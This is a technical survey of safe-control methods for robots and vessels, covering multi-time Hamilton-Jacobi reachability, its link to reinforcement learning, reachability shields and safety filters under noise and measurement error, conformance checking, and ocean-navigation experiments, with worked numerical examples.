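In the example, let T = 10 and α = 1. The vehicle starts from x = 0 at t = 0 and meets the target at t = 4, so J = −(10 − 4) = −6. This starting state is in the tube for tf = 5, which requires J ≤ −5, but not in the tube for tf = 3, which requires J ≤ −7.

If the vehicle starts from x = 0 at t = 2 instead, the target is already at 5. They approach each other at 1.5 m/s, so the trip takes 5/1.5 = 3.33 s. The same solution also covers later departures from x = 0:

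| Start time | Target's position at the start | Earliest arrival | J | Time to reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | −6 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 5.33 | −4.67 | 3.33 |
| 6 | 3 | 8 | −2 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 9.5 | 1.25 | Not by T | 0.5 | – |

In the last row, the vehicle can only reach 0.5 by t = 10, when the target is at 1, so the value is the remaining distance.

For states to the left of the target that can reach it by T, the solution is J = −6 + (2/3)(t − x), with slope 2/3 in time and −2/3 in x. The best control is full speed to the right, which makes ∇J·f equal to −2/3, so the equation holds. For tf = 5, setting J ≤ −5 at t = 0 gives x ≥ −1.5, so the left edge of the tube is at −1.5. This matches a direct calculation, since the target is at 3.5 at t = 5 and the vehicle can travel at most 5 m by then.

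The solution also provides a controller, which always picks the action that minimizes ∇J·f(x, u, t). It avoids the obstacles, reaches the target as early as possible, and gets as close as it can if the target is out of reach. A controller that minimizes only the final distance may reach the target later than necessary. In the example, the target will be at 1 when t = 10, so such a controller could stay near 0 for most of the run.

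### The forward counterpart

The forward version applies to a system, such as a drone launched from a ship, that starts from a moving set. The forward reachable tube for start time ts contains the states the drone can be in at time t if it leaves the ship at ts or later.

Doshi and colleagues obtain it by running the same construction backward in time, with the start set in place of the target. A state traced back into the start set stays there until time 0 and collects −α per unit of time. If t₀ is the latest possible departure, the new value function J̃ equals −α·t₀. The solver now begins with the terminal cost at time 0 and works forward, using

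∂J̃/∂t = −α − ∇J̃·g_S inside the start set but outside all obstacles

∂J̃/∂t = −∇J̃·g_O inside an obstacle

∂J̃/∂t = −max_u ∇J̃·f(x, u, t) everywhere else

where g_S moves a point along with the start set. The forward tube is { x : J̃(x, t) ≤ −α·ts }, and the latest departure, called the *time to leave*, is −J̃/α.

For example, suppose the ship is at 6 − 0.5t and the drone, which flies at up to 1 m/s, has to be at position 0 at t = 10. At t = 8 the ship is at 2, so a drone that leaves then needs exactly the remaining 2 s. With α = 1, J̃(0, 10) is therefore −8. The tube for ts = 5 contains this state, but the tube for ts = 9 does not, because a drone that leaves at t = 9 can only get to 0.5 by t = 10.

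The forward solution is less useful for control than the backward solution, which gives the best next action from the system's current state. The forward solution's optimal actions lead back in time from the destination to the start set, so an engineer has to compute the whole path before following it.

### Computing cost

On a grid with N_x points and N_t time steps, the multi-time method takes work proportional to N_x·N_t, the same order as one classical solution. If the end times are 100 consecutive time steps, solving the classical problem for each takes 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 passes over the grid, compared with 100 for the multi-time method. The main obstacle remains that N_x grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

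A computer cannot store an infinite terminal cost, so Doshi and colleagues replace it with a number larger than any distance in the grid. They remove states with this value from the final result because those states cannot avoid an obstacle. The solver uses a Lax-Friedrichs scheme, whose smoothing can blur the jump in value at the edge of the removed region.

The choice of α does not affect the exact solution, but it can reduce rounding errors. For a mission of 100 hours, α = 0.01 per hour keeps the negative values between −1 and 0. (The paper recommends an α on the order of the problem's characteristic time, but values of about 1 require the inverse of that time.)

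### Three tests

The first test has a known exact solution. A vehicle moves in the plane at a speed of 0.5, the target is a square moving at 1.5, and the obstacle is a smaller square moving in the same direction at 1. Doshi and colleagues computed the tubes for three start times and for end times up to 0.5, then drew them over the exact tubes. They describe the computed and exact tubes as effectively identical but do not report the size of the numerical error. The earlier method of Fisac, Chen and colleagues produced the tubes only for an end time of 0.5.

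The second test uses a Dubins car, a standard model of a vehicle that drives at constant speed and can only steer. Its state is two position coordinates and a heading. The target and the obstacle move in the same direction, with the target moving twice as fast. The solution shows a triangular region behind the obstacle where a car with a given heading can no longer avoid a collision.

Doshi and colleagues also used one solution to determine how the best route depends on the departure time. For one starting position, they let the car choose its initial heading. If it leaves early, it drives straight to the target, passing in front of the obstacle. If it leaves somewhat later, it has to detour around the front. If it waits long enough, it passes behind the obstacle. If the initial heading is fixed, the travel time first falls and then rises as the departure is delayed.

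In the third test, an underwater vehicle moves through a simulated current of heavy salt water that flows down a slope and forms eddies. The travel times form a regular pattern around the target before the current arrives, and an irregular pattern that changes over time afterward. This test shows that the method can use a complicated flow field, but there is no exact solution to compare the results with. None of the three tests includes a measured computing time.

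### What must be known in advance

The solver needs the motion of the target, every obstacle and any current for the whole period up to T. The target and obstacle sets must move continuously, so they cannot jump or disappear. The solution does not include obstacles that a sensor first detects during the run.

The equation minimizes over the control but includes no opposing disturbance, so its tubes show what the system can achieve if everything moves exactly as modeled. They do not account for process noise, and the guarantee does not hold when ocean currents are known only from an imperfect forecast.

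The altered dynamics also cause a problem if an obstacle passes over the target before T. Suppose a vehicle can reach a stationary target at t = 4, and a large obstacle covers the target at t = 8. With T = 10, the altered dynamics hold the vehicle in the target until the obstacle hits it, which makes the cost of the early arrival infinite. The formula can then leave the vehicle's starting state out of the tube for tf = 5, although the vehicle would have arrived safely by then. Choosing a T before the overlap avoids the error.

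### Running costs and reinforcement learning

The multi-time value consists of a running cost and a terminal cost, so it fits the standard reinforcement learning update, which adds up rewards over time. Hamilton-Jacobi safety methods usually depend on the smallest distance during a run, which does not fit this update. Under the altered dynamics, an agent that receives a reward of α per second in the target and a penalty equal to the final distance at T would have an optimal total reward of −J.

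Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, study a closely related value function:

V(x, t) = inf_u ∫ h ds, from t to T

The running cost h is zero outside the target, and at every point inside, at least one control makes it negative. There is no terminal cost, and the dynamics are not altered. Solanki and colleagues prove that V is negative for the states from which the system can enter the target before T, and zero for all others. The states where V is negative therefore form the backward reachable tube for end time T.

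One direction of the proof is immediate, because a path that never enters the target has zero cost. The other direction requires the target to be an open set, meaning that every point in it has some room on all sides within the set. A path that enters the target can therefore stay inside for at least a short time and accumulate a negative cost.

Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards. Here, the discount multiplies the cost at time s by e^(−λ(s − t)), where λ is the discount rate. Because this factor is always positive, it changes the size of V but not its sign, so the tube stays the same. According to Solanki and colleagues, this is an advantage over an earlier discounted formulation based on the minimum over time, whose safe set can differ from the true one.

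The discount also makes *value iteration* converge. This procedure starts from any bounded guess Ψ for the value function and repeatedly applies the update

new Ψ(x, τ) = inf over controls of { discounted cost over a step of length σ + e^(−λσ)·Ψ(next state, τ − σ) }

where τ is the remaining time. Each update reduces the largest error by at least the factor e^(−λσ). With λ = 1 and σ = 0.05, the factor is about 0.951, so 100 updates reduce the error to at most 0.7% of its initial size. Solanki and colleagues also prove that if a computer approximates the motion and cost in each step, the result converges to the viscosity solution as the steps become shorter.

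These proofs concern updates over the whole state space, not a neural network trained on samples. Solanki and colleagues trained a network on a double integrator, whose state is position and velocity and whose control is acceleration. Compared with a grid solution, the network's values had a mean error of 0.0215 and a maximum error of 0.1006.

Errors of this kind can matter a great deal. The exact value outside the tube is zero, so a small negative error there makes an unreachable target look reachable. Late arrivals are also hard to detect. If λ = 1 and the running cost is at most 1 in magnitude, a state that needs 5 s to reach the target has a value between −0.0067 and 0. Even in their grid solution, Solanki and colleagues could not extract the tube's boundary directly from the zero level, so they took the boundary from a classical solution and checked that all values inside it were negative.

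The experiment with the network did not test the boundary, because it had no time limit. A double integrator can reach the target from every state given enough time, so the tube is the whole plane. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) point out this property in their own test of the same system, in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*. They therefore added a Dubins car that has to avoid a region, and the boundary their network learned closely matched the one from a grid solver.

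El-Hajj and colleagues keep the minimum over time but discount it in a way that preserves its sign, and they prove that value iteration also converges for this version. Without a time limit, the discount drives the value toward zero for every state that never reaches the target, so the tube contains only the states with strictly negative values. They leave open whether training with a neural network always converges.

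Neither paper directly covers multi-time reachability. Both assume a fixed target and dynamics that do not change over time, the setting where the multi-time method offers no advantage. Both also leave disturbances to future work. Adding time to the state could account for moving targets, but it would add a dimension.

The value function of Solanki and colleagues also contains less information. Because the system can leave the target again, the size of V depends on how long it stays and how deep inside it gets, so V does not reveal the arrival time. Adding a discount to the multi-time cost would preserve this information. A system that arrives at t* and stays in the target would have the value

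−(α/λ)·(e^(−λ(t* − t)) − e^(−λ(T − t)))

which still corresponds to exactly one arrival time. The proof that each update shrinks the error needs only a bounded running cost, so it would apply here as well. The proof for short time steps would not, because it assumes that the cost and the dynamics have no jumps.

### Use with learned policies

No published work appears to use a multi-time value function to filter or train a learned policy. Research that combines Hamilton-Jacobi reachability with reinforcement learning more broadly is much more developed. Ganai and colleagues review many methods that learn a reachability value function and a policy together.

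So far, multi-time reachability has mainly been used as the controller itself. In *Stranding Risk for Underactuated Vessels in Complex Ocean Currents*, Doering, Wiggert and colleagues (2023) use it to steer low-powered vessels around shallow water, without a learned policy. In *Maximizing Seaweed Growth on Autonomous Farms*, Killer, Wiggert and colleagues (2023) replace the cost for reaching a target with a reward for seaweed growth. They considered reinforcement learning but were unsure whether it would work for objectives that span long periods.

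*Safe Connectivity Maintenance of Underactuated Multi-Agent Networks in Dynamic Oceanic Environments* (Hoischen, Wiggert and Tomlin, 2023) comes closest to using a shield. Multi-time reachability guides each of 30 vessels to the target without considering the others, and a separate controller fills the shield's role by keeping them from colliding or losing contact. When planning used forecasts, this controller reduced the share of missions with a collision from 39.1% to 0.7%. A learned policy could replace multi-time reachability in this design, but Hoischen and colleagues did not test one.

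The closest related work on training is *TTR-Based Reward for Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Model Priors* (2019), which bases an agent's reward on the time to reach a goal but does not use the multi-time formulation.

A multi-time version of the least restrictive filter would be simple to build. It would require the next state to satisfy J ≤ −α(T − tf), where tf is a chosen deadline. In the example on the line, suppose the vehicle starts from 0 at t = 0 and the deadline is 5 s. If the agent does nothing, the filter would intervene after 1.5 s, when the target is at 5.25 and the vehicle needs all of the remaining 3.5 s to meet it. Any disturbance that slowed the vehicle after that would make it miss the deadline.

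## How each method guarantees safety under process noise and measurement error

Multi-time reachability assumes the vehicle's motion is fully known. The polynomial-zonotope shield and the Hamilton-Jacobi safety filter both allow for process noise, and in simple cases they give the same guarantees. Their guarantees differ when safety depends on reacting to the noise, and the two methods handle measurement error differently. Both need bounds on the noise, which engineers have to obtain from data.

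### Process noise

In the earlier example of the braking car, the car travels at 10 m/s, full braking slows it at 5 m/s², and noise changes this deceleration by up to 1 m/s². The reachability algorithm represents the noise with independent generators and adds new ones at every time step.

With steps of 0.1 s, and noise that stays constant within a step, there are ten of these generators after 1 s. Noise in the first step changes the car's speed for almost the whole second, so it can shift the final position by up to 0.095 m, while noise in the last step can shift it by only 0.005 m. Each generator has its own factor, so all ten factors can take their worst values together, giving a total shift of up to 0.5 m. The shield's safety condition therefore treats the face of the wall as 0.5 m closer to the car.

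In the Hamilton-Jacobi game, the noise is the opposing player, so the car's value, s − v²/8, already includes its effect. The filter needs no extra margin for noise while the car is driving.

Methods that learn the value function have mostly ignored adversarial disturbances. Ganai and colleagues list 14 main works, seven of them model-free. Six of the 14 consider an adversarial disturbance, and all six use an explicit model of the system. Oh and colleagues have since trained a value function against a learned disturbance in a simulator whose equations they treated as unknown. The robustness of such a result depends on the strength of the learned disturbance, because the computed value is too high if training misses a more damaging one.

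### Measurement error

Suppose the measured distance can be wrong by up to 0.3 m and the measured speed by up to 0.2 m/s. To account for this, the shield starts the reachability analysis from a larger set, the measured state plus the error set V. For the car, this adds two independent generators, 0.3 m in distance and 0.2 m/s in speed. After 1 s, they can shift the position by 0.3 m and 0.2 m, so together with the noise they have the same effect as moving the wall 1 m closer to the car.

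Kochdumper and colleagues require independent generators for V, the set of measurement errors. If the generators were dependent, the optimizer could choose the measurement error along with the action, using whichever error makes the action look safe.

After t seconds, the total margin is 0.3 + 0.2t + 0.5t². If the car brakes fully from a measured distance s_m and a measured speed of 10 m/s, the safety condition is

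s_m − 10t + 2.5t² > 0.3 + 0.2t + 0.5t²

or s_m > 0.3 + 10.2t − 2t². The right side is largest at t = 2.55 s, where it equals 0.3 + 10.2²/8 = 13.3 m. The planning horizon has to include that moment, or the shield will accept shorter distances.

The Hamilton-Jacobi value needs an extra step, because V(x) assumes that the controller knows x. Fisac and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. To allow for measurement error, the filter can evaluate V at every state consistent with the measurement and use the lowest result. For the car, the worst such state is 0.3 m closer and 0.2 m/s faster than measured, so the condition is

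s_m − 0.3 − 10.2²/8 ≥ 0

which again gives 13.3 m, compared with 12.5 m for noise alone.

The filter repeats this check with each new measurement, so the guarantee has to hold through a series of uncertain decisions. It holds for the car because full braking is the safest action whatever the true state is. When the lowest value reaches zero, the true value is still at least zero, and braking keeps it from falling.

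The next measurement can still make a safe car appear unsafe. Suppose the car is exactly on the boundary, at 12.5 m and 10 m/s, and the sensors read 12.2 m and 10.2 m/s. The worst state consistent with this reading has a value of −1.6 m. The filter should keep braking. It can also discard states that the car could not have reached since the previous measurement.

Other systems have no action that is safe in all the consistent states. Consider a cart on a line with

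x′ = u + d, |u| ≤ 1, |d| ≤ 0.5

that must stay between −1 and 1. The control is stronger than the disturbance, so a controller that knows the position can keep the cart inside from anywhere in this interval. The value is 1 − |x|. Suppose a poor sensor with an error of up to 1 reads 0. The cart can then be anywhere from −1 to 1, and the lowest value over these positions is 0, which passes the check. But a cart at 1 needs u ≤ −0.5 and a cart at −1 needs u ≥ 0.5, so no single action is safe for both.

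The filter must therefore find one action that preserves safety for every state consistent with the measurement. The cart has such an action whenever the error is below 1, because pushing against the sign of the reading moves it in the correct direction at both ends. A general solution would define the value function on sets of possible states instead of single states, which would take far more computation.

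### Fixed plans and controllers that react

The two methods agree on the car because its best response is the same regardless of the noise, whereas the cart's best response depends on where the disturbance has pushed it.

Suppose the cart starts at 0, the controller measures its position exactly, and the task is to stay between −1 and 1 for 4 s. A basic shield searches for a plan u(t), fixed in advance, that is safe for every disturbance. Over 4 s, the disturbance can move the cart up to 0.5·4 = 2 in either direction from its planned position. The possible end positions therefore span an interval of length 4, but the allowed interval has length 2, so every fixed plan fails. The best fixed plan, u = 0, is safe for only 2 s.

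The Hamilton-Jacobi solution lets the control respond to the current position. To the right of the center, the control can push left at 1 while the disturbance pushes right at no more than 0.5, so the cart moves back toward the center at 0.5 or faster. The value never has to fall, and the cart can stay safe indefinitely from any position in the interval.

The shield accepts a plan only if the plan is safe for the whole horizon. With a 4 s horizon, it therefore rejects every plan, even though frequent replanning would keep the cart within its allowed positions. With a 1 s horizon, it would find a plan from every allowed position, but each plan would guarantee safety for only 1 s.

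### Adding feedback to the shield

Kochdumper and colleagues address this with a control law that reacts to deviations:

u(t) = u_ref(t) + K(x(t) − x_ref(t))

The reference input u_ref is the plan, and x_ref is the path that the system would follow without noise. The fixed matrix K determines how strongly the controller corrects deviations from that path. The reachability algorithm adds u_ref and x_ref to the state and encloses the motion of the whole system, including the corrections. The optimizer then chooses u_ref.

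For the cart with K = −1, the deviation e = x − x_ref follows e′ = −e + d. After t seconds, |e| is at most 0.5(1 − exp(−t)). At 4 s this bound is 0.49, compared with 2 without feedback, so the shield can verify the plan u_ref = 0.

The corrections use part of the control's range. Kochdumper and colleagues therefore require the complete input, including the correction, to stay within U. The cart's correction can reach almost 0.5, which leaves a range of about −0.5 to 0.5 for the plan. A stronger K keeps the cart closer to its path, but over a long horizon the correction still needs about half the range to cancel the disturbance.

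In this example, the feedback law allows everything that the Hamilton-Jacobi solution allows. Even from x = 1, the plan can use u_ref = −0.5 for 2 s and then 0. For a nonlinear system, the feedback law may allow less, because the shield fixes K in advance while the Hamilton-Jacobi solution optimizes over all possible reactions.

The driving shield that prevented all collisions in 2,000 traffic scenarios uses this kind of feedback because the process noise assumed in those scenarios is large. Kochdumper and colleagues chose K with a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard method that balances deviations against control effort.

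The printed feedback law uses the true state x, but a robot can react only to a measured state. With a measurement error v, the law becomes

u = u_ref + K(x + v − x_ref)

so the error acts as a further disturbance for as long as the controller is running. Adding V to the starting set does not cover this effect.

Suppose the cart's position sensor can be wrong by 0.2. An analysis that includes this error only at the start gives a largest deviation of 0.49 at 4 s. If the error also enters through the feedback, the deviation can reach 0.69. If the allowed region were from −0.5 to 0.5, a plan could pass the first analysis and still leave the region.

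A strong K also amplifies measurement errors. With K = −1, the correction can reach about 0.9, which leaves only 0.1 for the plan. With K = −5, it could reach 2.5, beyond the control's limit of 1. The shield must use the measured state in both the motion and the input constraint to detect when the correction takes up too much of the control range.

### Obtaining the bounds by conformance checking

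All of these guarantees assume that W and V contain the real noise and measurement errors. Conformance checking derives such sets from recordings of the real system. Its most common form, *reachset conformance*, requires the model's reachable set to contain every recorded measurement (Tang and Althoff, 2024, *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*). If the real system stays inside the model's reachable sets, and those sets do not touch an obstacle, the real system does not touch it either. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses this argument to transfer a safety proof from a model to the real system.

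*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) computes the uncertainty sets with a linear program. The engineer supplies a model and the shapes of the uncertainty sets. The program scales these sets so that the model's reachable sets contain all recordings but stay as small as possible.

As an example, suppose a robot should stand still at position 0. Process noise can move it by up to p in each time step, and its sensor can be wrong by up to q. After k steps, the model allows measurements up to kp + q from 0. The recording shows a deviation of 0.1 m after one step and 0.3 m after five, with smaller deviations than 0.1 m in between. The sets must therefore satisfy

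p + q ≥ 0.1 and 5p + q ≥ 0.3

The program minimizes the sum of the allowed deviations over the five steps, 15p + 5q. The solution is p = q = 0.05 m, with a total of 1 m. Attributing all the deviation to measurement error, with p = 0 and q = 0.3 m, would also cover the data, but with a total of 1.5 m. For nonlinear models, Lützow and colleagues linearize the motion around a reference path and enlarge the model's uncertainty to compensate for the linearization error.

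Reachset conformance is enough for collision checks, which compare reachable sets with obstacles at each time. Lützow and colleagues also consider a stricter relation, *simulation conformance*, which requires the model to reproduce each measured change from one state to the next. Simulation conformance is closer to what a Hamilton-Jacobi filter needs, because the filter's value function assumes that the disturbance stays within its bound at every state.

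Lützow and colleagues prove conformance for the recorded runs. A finite set of recordings cannot prove that the bounds hold in every future run, so they also derive a bound on the probability that conformance holds for an unseen run. This probability bound needs no assumption about the form of the distribution, but new runs must come from the same distribution as the recordings. If a car's data were recorded on a dry floor, for example, the probability bound does not apply on a wet floor. When the recordings are noisy, the guarantee covers the measured quantities, not the true ones.

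### The F1tenth racecar

Kochdumper and colleagues tested the complete procedure on an F1tenth car, a small racecar that is 0.51 m long and 0.31 m wide. Its model has five state variables, namely two position coordinates, speed, heading, and an accumulated speed error that the car's low-level speed controller uses. The shield chooses a desired speed between 0 and 0.5 m/s and a steering input between −0.3 and 0.3. Conformance checking on recordings from the real car gave these bounds:

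| Quantity | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Process noise in acceleration | −0.007 m/s² | 0.0035 m/s² |
| Process noise in turning rate | −0.0104 rad/s | 0.0132 rad/s |
| Measurement error in x-position | −0.0584 m | 0.0446 m |
| Measurement error in y-position | −0.0438 m | 0.0466 m |
| Measurement error in speed | −0.0933 m/s | 0.0561 m/s |
| Measurement error in heading | −0.0446 rad | 0.0593 rad |
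| Measurement error in accumulated speed error | −0.0005 m | 0 m |

(The paper prints the measurement errors with units for rates of change. The table uses the units of the state variables themselves.)

The measurement errors matter much more than the process noise here. At top speed, the car covers 1 m during the 2 s planning horizon. A heading error of 0.059 rad shifts its final position about 6 cm sideways, and the position error contributes up to about 5 cm. The noise in the turning rate adds only 1.3 cm. With so little process noise, the car's possible positions under a fixed plan spread very little in 2 s, and the shield used two constant segments without feedback.

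The car detected obstacles with a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, and the shield enclosed the measured points in polytopes. A particle filter estimated the car's position and heading from the same measurements by tracking many guesses and keeping the plausible ones. Kochdumper and colleagues trained the agent without the shield, on four maps that differed slightly from the real course. On the real car, the shield solved a mixed-integer quadratic program in 0.14 s on average and began a new plan as soon as the previous computation finished.

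The car crashed into an obstacle without the shield, but avoided the obstacle and reached the goal when the shield was on. The experiment shows that the shield can run on a small onboard computer and that its corrections still let the agent complete the task. However, the paper doesn't report repeated runs, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often the real errors exceed the bounds. The particle filter is a particular concern because its error in an unfamiliar place could be larger than any in the recordings.

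### Learning the disturbance bound during operation

A single disturbance bound for all states has to cover the largest disturbance at any state. Fisac and colleagues instead treat the disturbance as an unknown function of the state and estimate it while the system runs. Each difference between the observed motion and the motion predicted by the model is a sample of the disturbance. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical method for estimating functions from noisy samples, then gives a mean and standard deviation for the disturbance at each state. The bound is an interval around the mean that widens as the required confidence increases.

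Suppose the estimate for the braking car is 0.2 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s² at all speeds. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations to each side, from −0.39 to 0.79 m/s². The guaranteed deceleration rises from 4 to 4.21 m/s², and the distance needed to stop from 10 m/s falls from 12.5 to 11.9 m. More data can therefore enlarge the safe set and give the agent more freedom, but the interval stays wide in states that the system has rarely visited.

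Bansal and colleagues note that the resulting guarantee combines worst-case and probabilistic reasoning. The controller is safe against every disturbance inside the bound, but the bound is correct only with a chosen probability at each state. The probability that it is correct at many states at once is lower. If the errors at 100 states were independent, a 95% bound would hold at all of them less than 1% of the time. Errors at neighboring states are closely related, so the true probability is higher, but it can still be well below 95%.

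Fisac and colleagues therefore keep checking the disturbance bound between updates. The bound has to be correct only along one level set of the value function, so if new observations make it look unreliable near the boundary, the filter can intervene early, at a higher value. Their theory gives a minimum time for which a correct bound stays correct. For example, suppose the disturbance is 0.2 inside its bound, the disturbance and the bound together change by at most 0.1 per unit of distance in the state space, and the state moves at most 10 units per second. The bound then holds for at least 0.2/(0.1·10) = 0.2 s.

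This check was tested on a quadrotor learning to follow a vertical path close to the ground. A fan created a disturbance the quadrotor had never encountered. The filter used the check to detect the mismatch and kept the quadrotor out of the uncertain region. Without the check, the quadrotor could hit the ground even though a robust safety controller was active.

### When a bound is wrong

If the real disturbance exceeds its assumed bound, the proof no longer applies. Suppose the car starts to brake 12.5 m from the wall at 10 m/s, but ice reduces its deceleration by 1.5 m/s² instead of the assumed 1 m/s². It slows at only 3.5 m/s² and hits the wall at 3.5 m/s. A wrong bound does not always lead to a crash, because the real disturbance may exceed it only briefly or push in a harmless direction.

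The wider the bounds, the more distance the car needs to stop. If the engineer assumes noise of up to 2 m/s², the car needs 16.7 m, and with 5 m/s² no distance is safe because the noise could cancel the brakes completely. Oh and colleagues describe the disturbance set as part of the system's *operational design domain*, the conditions under which it should work safely. The guarantee does not hold outside these conditions.

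Forward reachable sets can be used during operation to test the model and the assumed bounds on process noise and measurement error. If a new measurement lies outside the predicted set, even after allowing for measurement error, the model or one of the bounds must be wrong. A measurement inside the set does not prove that they are correct, since the noise may exceed its bound without pushing the system outside the set.

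### Ocean currents stronger than the vessel

Engineers can add an opposing disturbance to multi-time reachability by letting it maximize the cost that the control minimizes. In the earlier example, a vehicle with a speed of 1 m/s meets a target at 6 − 0.5t after 4 s. If a disturbance can slow the vehicle by 0.2 m/s, the guaranteed arrival time becomes 6/1.3 = 4.6 s. This approach generally fails when the disturbance is stronger than the control, which is normal for low-powered vessels, the main application of multi-time reachability so far.

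Wiggert, Doshi and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Underactuated Agents by Hitchhiking Forecast Flows*, study a vessel that propels itself at 0.1 m/s and uses ocean currents of up to 2 m/s to reach its destination. Current forecasts have a typical error of 0.2 m/s. Even if the error never exceeded that, in the worst case it could push the vessel in any direction at a net speed of 0.1 m/s, or 8.6 km per day, so no controller could guarantee arrival or safety for long.

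Wiggert and colleagues therefore measured how often the vessel succeeds. They compute a new value function each day, when a new forecast arrives. Between forecasts, the vessel repeatedly looks up the best direction for its actual position, which has the same effect as replanning the rest of the route each time.

The experiments simulated 1,152 missions in the Gulf of Mexico, each of which the vessel could have completed in 20 to 120 hours with perfect knowledge of the currents. The vessel had 150 hours to arrive. In the first setting, the true currents came from the same ocean model as the forecasts, which made the forecast error unrealistically small. In the second, the true currents came from a different model and the error was realistic. Only 837 of the missions were possible in the second setting.

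| Controller | Success with small forecast error | Success with realistic forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-time reachability | 99.0% | 82.3% |
| Classical backward reachability | 97.6% | 79.1% |
| Classical version made robust to 0.05 m/s | 96.6% | 78.6% |
| Steering straight at the target | 84.9% | 77.9% |
| Following waypoints on the planned path | 94.7% | 67.1% |

With realistic errors, multi-time reachability was the only method that did significantly better than steering straight at the target, by 4.4 percentage points. Forecast quality made a larger difference than the choice of reachability method. The robust version did not help, probably because it allowed for only a quarter of the typical error, which made it more cautious without covering the errors that occurred.

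The poor result for waypoints helps explain why replanning works. Suppose a forecast error of 0.2 m/s pushes the vessel sideways for five hours, leaving it 3.6 km from its planned path. Returning to the path at 0.1 m/s would take ten hours, even if the error disappeared. Replanning looks for the fastest route from the new position, which may use a different current. This improves the vessel's chances because forecast errors change over time and do not always push it away from the target. Replanning gives no guarantee, because a persistent error can carry the vessel away faster than any new plan can bring it back.

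Stranding is a more serious failure than a late arrival. Doering and colleagues first simulated 10,000 vessels drifting freely in the Northeast Pacific, using 2022 currents. They counted a vessel as stranded if it entered water less than 150 m deep. Within 10 days, 1.67% stranded, and within 90 days, 5.04% did. The 90-day figure is a minimum, because 18.75% of the vessels left the region and were counted as safe.

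The controllers were then tested on 1,146 missions with targets close to shallow water. Each mission would take the vessel five to nine days with perfect knowledge of the currents and no obstacles, and the vessel had ten days to complete it.

| Controller | Stranded | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-time reachability with obstacles | 0.96% | 37.26% |
| Same, but steers away from obstacles within 20 km | 1.31% | 37.17% |
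| Multi-time reachability with a small disturbance | 1.92% | 33.16% |
| Without obstacles in planning, but steers away within 20 km | 2.53% | 36.82% |
| Multi-time reachability without obstacles | 4.71% | 36.91% |
| Free floating | 4.89% | 2.53% |

Including the obstacles in the value function reduced the number of stranded vessels from 54 to 11 without lowering the success rate. The fair comparison is with the 4.89% of free-floating vessels that stranded on the same missions, rather than with the 5.04%, because these missions were shorter and closer to danger.

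Planning that accounted for the current also worked better than reacting only to the distance from shallow water. A vessel that steers away only within 20 km of shallow water may already be in a current it cannot escape. Allowing for a small disturbance again made the results worse. The final paper gives this disturbance as 0.05 m/s, while an earlier version by Doering and colleagues gives 0.1 m/s, which would equal the vessel's entire propulsion.

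Most vessels avoided stranding but did not reach their destinations. Doering and colleagues attribute the low success rates to longer missions with less spare time, routes that obstacles may have blocked, and tidal currents near the shore that the forecasts did not include.

In *Optimal mean-time path planning for unmanned underwater vehicles*, Valyou, Brandman and Lee (2026) include the uncertainty of the currents in the Hamilton-Jacobi equations themselves. They start from several possible forecasts, each with a probability, and look for the single path with the shortest average travel time. One equation describes this average, and further equations describe the travel time under each forecast.

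For example, a vehicle that moves at 1 m/s through the water has to travel 9 km, and two equally likely forecasts predict a 0.5 m/s current either with it or against it. The trip takes 6,000 s with the current and 18,000 s against it, for an average of 12,000 s. Averaging the currents first would give zero current and a misleading 9,000 s. The method chooses this direct path over a 13 km detour through still water that takes 13,000 s under both forecasts, even though the direct path's worst case is 5,000 s longer.

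Valyou and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address the worst case. They also assume that the vehicle is faster than the current everywhere, so it can reach every point. The vessels in the Gulf of Mexico and the Northeast Pacific do not meet this condition.

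## State dimension, computing time and tightness of the two methods

The position of a vessel drifting in a current needs only two state variables, so a grid solver can recompute the value function every day. Most robots have more state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a system with three variables has a million grid points and one with six has 10¹², which take 4 terabytes to store at 4 bytes each. A filter with a finite horizon also needs the values for every time step, so 100 time steps would take 400 terabytes.

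A coarser grid saves memory but loses accuracy. With 50 points per variable, the six-variable grid takes 62.5 gigabytes, which fits in a large workstation's memory. But for a position variable that ranges over 20 m, neighboring grid points are about 40 cm apart. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) puts the practical limit at about five state variables, close to the six that Ganai and colleagues found in their survey.

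The computing time of conservative polynomialization grows much more slowly. Kochdumper and colleagues give it as n⁵ for n state variables, so going from three variables to six multiplies it by 32 instead of a million. However, n includes the variables that the shield adds to the system. With feedback, their driving model grows from four variables to ten: four for the car, two for the reference input and four for the reference path. By the same formula, this increase multiplies the computing time by about 100.

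### Work before and during operation

During operation, a Hamilton-Jacobi filter only looks up the value function and its gradient at the current state, whereas the shield must compute a reachable set and solve a mixed-integer program at every planning step.

The shield can also compute the reachable sets in advance. It starts the analysis from a larger set of states and later inserts the factors of the actual state, which polynomial zonotopes preserve. Because a larger starting set makes the enclosure less accurate, the engineer divides the state space into pieces and computes one reachable set for each. The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of variables divided. Symmetry can reduce that number. For example, a car moves the same way wherever it is and whichever way it points, so its position and heading need no division.

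| System | State variables | Planning horizon | Precomputed sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1tenth racecar | 5 | 2 s | 5 |
| Car in traffic | 4 | 0.8 s | 60 |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 0.5 s | 256 |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 10 | 3 s | 1 |

The quadrotor in a vertical plane has four variables left after its position is removed, and 256 sets would correspond to dividing the range of each variable into four pieces. At that resolution, eight remaining variables would need 65,536 sets. The number of sets therefore grows exponentially with the number of variables, as on a grid, but with about four pieces per variable instead of 100 points.

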